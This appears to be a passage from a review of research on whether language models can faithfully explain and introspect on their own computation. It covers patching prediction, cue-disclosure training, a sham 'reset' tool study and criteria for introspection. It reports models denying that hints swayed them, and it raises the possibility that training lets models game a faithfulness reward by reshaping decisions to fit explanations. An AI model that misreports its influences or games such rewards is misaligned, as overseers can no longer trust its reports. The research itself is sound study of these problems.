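Llama-3.1-8B learned to describe its own features faster than Qwen did. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score. The researchers did not test how fast a model closely related to Llama learns. They give a trained copy a direction taken from the original model, much as an NLA receives an activation, so none of these models observes its own computation as it happens.

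The same team also trained models to predict the results of activation patching. For example, if activations from a sentence about Rome replace some of those for "Paris is the capital of", the trained copy has to predict whether the original model's answer will change, and to what. Qwen3-8B predicted its own results exactly in 64.0 per cent of cases, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B predicting Qwen's and 5.0 per cent for Qwen without training.

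This training target comes closer to mechanism than the others discussed here. However, when the researchers trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activation, Qwen still scored 59.9 per cent, more than Llama did with the activation. Most of Qwen's success must have come from the text and the location of the change. Its advantage over Llama may therefore come from sharing the original model's weights, which would let it simulate the original's answers, as Binder and colleagues suggest for self-prediction.

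Models had the largest advantage in explaining themselves when the question was about input dependence. The researchers added a hint such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and asked what the model would answer without it. After training, Qwen was right about itself 83.4 per cent of the time, while Llama was right about Qwen 58.1 per cent of the time. Llama was right about itself 63.8 per cent of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 56.7 per cent of the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although removing the hint changed its answer in two-thirds of the test questions. So training can correct a model's denials that a hint matters, at least when someone asks about that hint.

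### Training explanations to be faithful

Users won't ask about a cue they don't suspect, so an explanation has to mention it unprompted. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (July 2026) uses the planted-cue experiment to train models to do this. In one example, the model has to say whether Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report to be helpful or to take credit. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". The model is rewarded for mentioning the word in its explanation if the insertion changes its answer from helpfulness to credit, and for leaving it out if the answer stays the same.

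The study measures success by the correlation, over a whole dataset, between whether an inserted word changes the model's answer and whether the model mentions that word. If inserted words change 50 answers out of 100, and the model mentions the word in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. A model that always or never mentioned the word would score zero.

The researchers first used examples to teach the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models' explanations still tended to omit the influential words. Reinforcement learning with the new reward then raised the explanations' correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions from a dataset held out of training.

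The gains carried over much less well to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama 3.1 8B improved somewhat at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion. Training on opinions did not help it disclose the effect of random words, and Qwen3-8B showed no transfer in either direction. A bank therefore could not assume that a model trained to disclose the effect of inserted words would also disclose its reaction to bad grammar.

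The study describes observable influence as a proxy for internal computation, so it trains models to report how their outputs depend on their inputs. A model could get the reward by learning which sorts of words tend to sway it, without using information about what happened in the case at hand. It could also increase its reward by changing its decisions to fit its explanations, because the training adjusts both. Binder and colleagues considered a similar possibility, that training had made their models more predictable, but found that the models' advantage in predicting themselves remained when they compared equally varied sets of answers.

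Admoni and colleagues trained models for attribution agreement. The gains carried over to new subjects but not to a second attribution method, so the models had apparently learned to satisfy a particular measure. The training did not make their answers less accurate, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same data produced much smaller gains. The predictive explanations that Hase and Potts trained for also concern how a model's outputs depend on its inputs.

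To train a model to report on its own mechanism, researchers would have to change something inside the model and reward it when its report changes to match. Some evidence suggests that this helps. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and others in which models reported an internal signal accurately by relying on other information that correlated with it. Training on cases where the researchers had altered the signal itself reduced this reliance.

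### Reports that follow the wording

Commercial models without such training readily report on their own state, and their reports are easy to sway. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model had to rate its distress from 1 (at ease) to 7. It could also use a tool described as clearing internal caches and restoring a neutral processing state. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete.

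After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. In a comparison condition, the extra tool only checked whether the system was working.

| Model | Fall in distress after "reset" tool | Fall after status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.52 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 1.38 | 0.57 |

The comparison between the tools matters because models may use a tool when their ratings are at a peak and about to fall anyway. There is little data for Claude and Gemini, which used the status check only about ten times each, and for GPT-5.1 the difference between the tools could be due to chance. Telling the models to ignore such language and rate only their progress did not remove the effect in Gemini or Grok. Given the same instruction, Claude never used the reset tool.

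Szeider concludes that the reports shifted with the wording even though the task remained impossible in all 200 runs. He did not measure the models' activations, which necessarily change when new text enters the conversation. He acknowledges this and compares the tool to a sugar pill, which can reduce a patient's pain and so make the patient's report of feeling better true. The ratings are therefore poor evidence of how a task is going, but they may be faithful reports of something inside the model.

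His test of which text was responsible is also imperfect. He replaced either the tool's description or its reply with a neutral version, but both neutral versions still told the model that its processing state was being reset.

### When a report counts as introspection

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which they define as dependence on internal states beyond what the input alone provides. The other is second-order computation, meaning the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "I produced this answer by guessing".

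Singh and colleagues found that some experiments fail to establish even privileged access. In one, earlier researchers had sorted short moral statements into two groups according to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, shown the model some examples, and asked it to sort new ones. The model did well, but this doesn't establish that it could sense its own activations, because a classifier that received only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on a direction in the activations unrelated to the statements' meaning, Llama's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

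The self-predictions that Binder and colleagues studied may satisfy the condition of privileged access, because a model that simulates itself uses something an outsider lacks. They do not establish second-order computation, since running a process is different from representing it. Concept injection does not establish it either. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and causally dependent on the activations, but the rule would not monitor anything in the sense that Singh and colleagues require. Lindsey includes a similar requirement in his own criteria and concedes that he did not directly show that it was met.

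A model can give a useful explanation without second-order computation. If the grammatical errors that led Gemma to reject a loan also reliably led it to mention grammar, its explanation would have causal access to them, however simple the connection. A bank could use that explanation without knowing whether Gemma represents its own representations. But each simple connection covers only certain causes. A mechanism that detects unusually large activations would not flag the influence of grammar, and a model trained to disclose inserted words may not disclose other influences.
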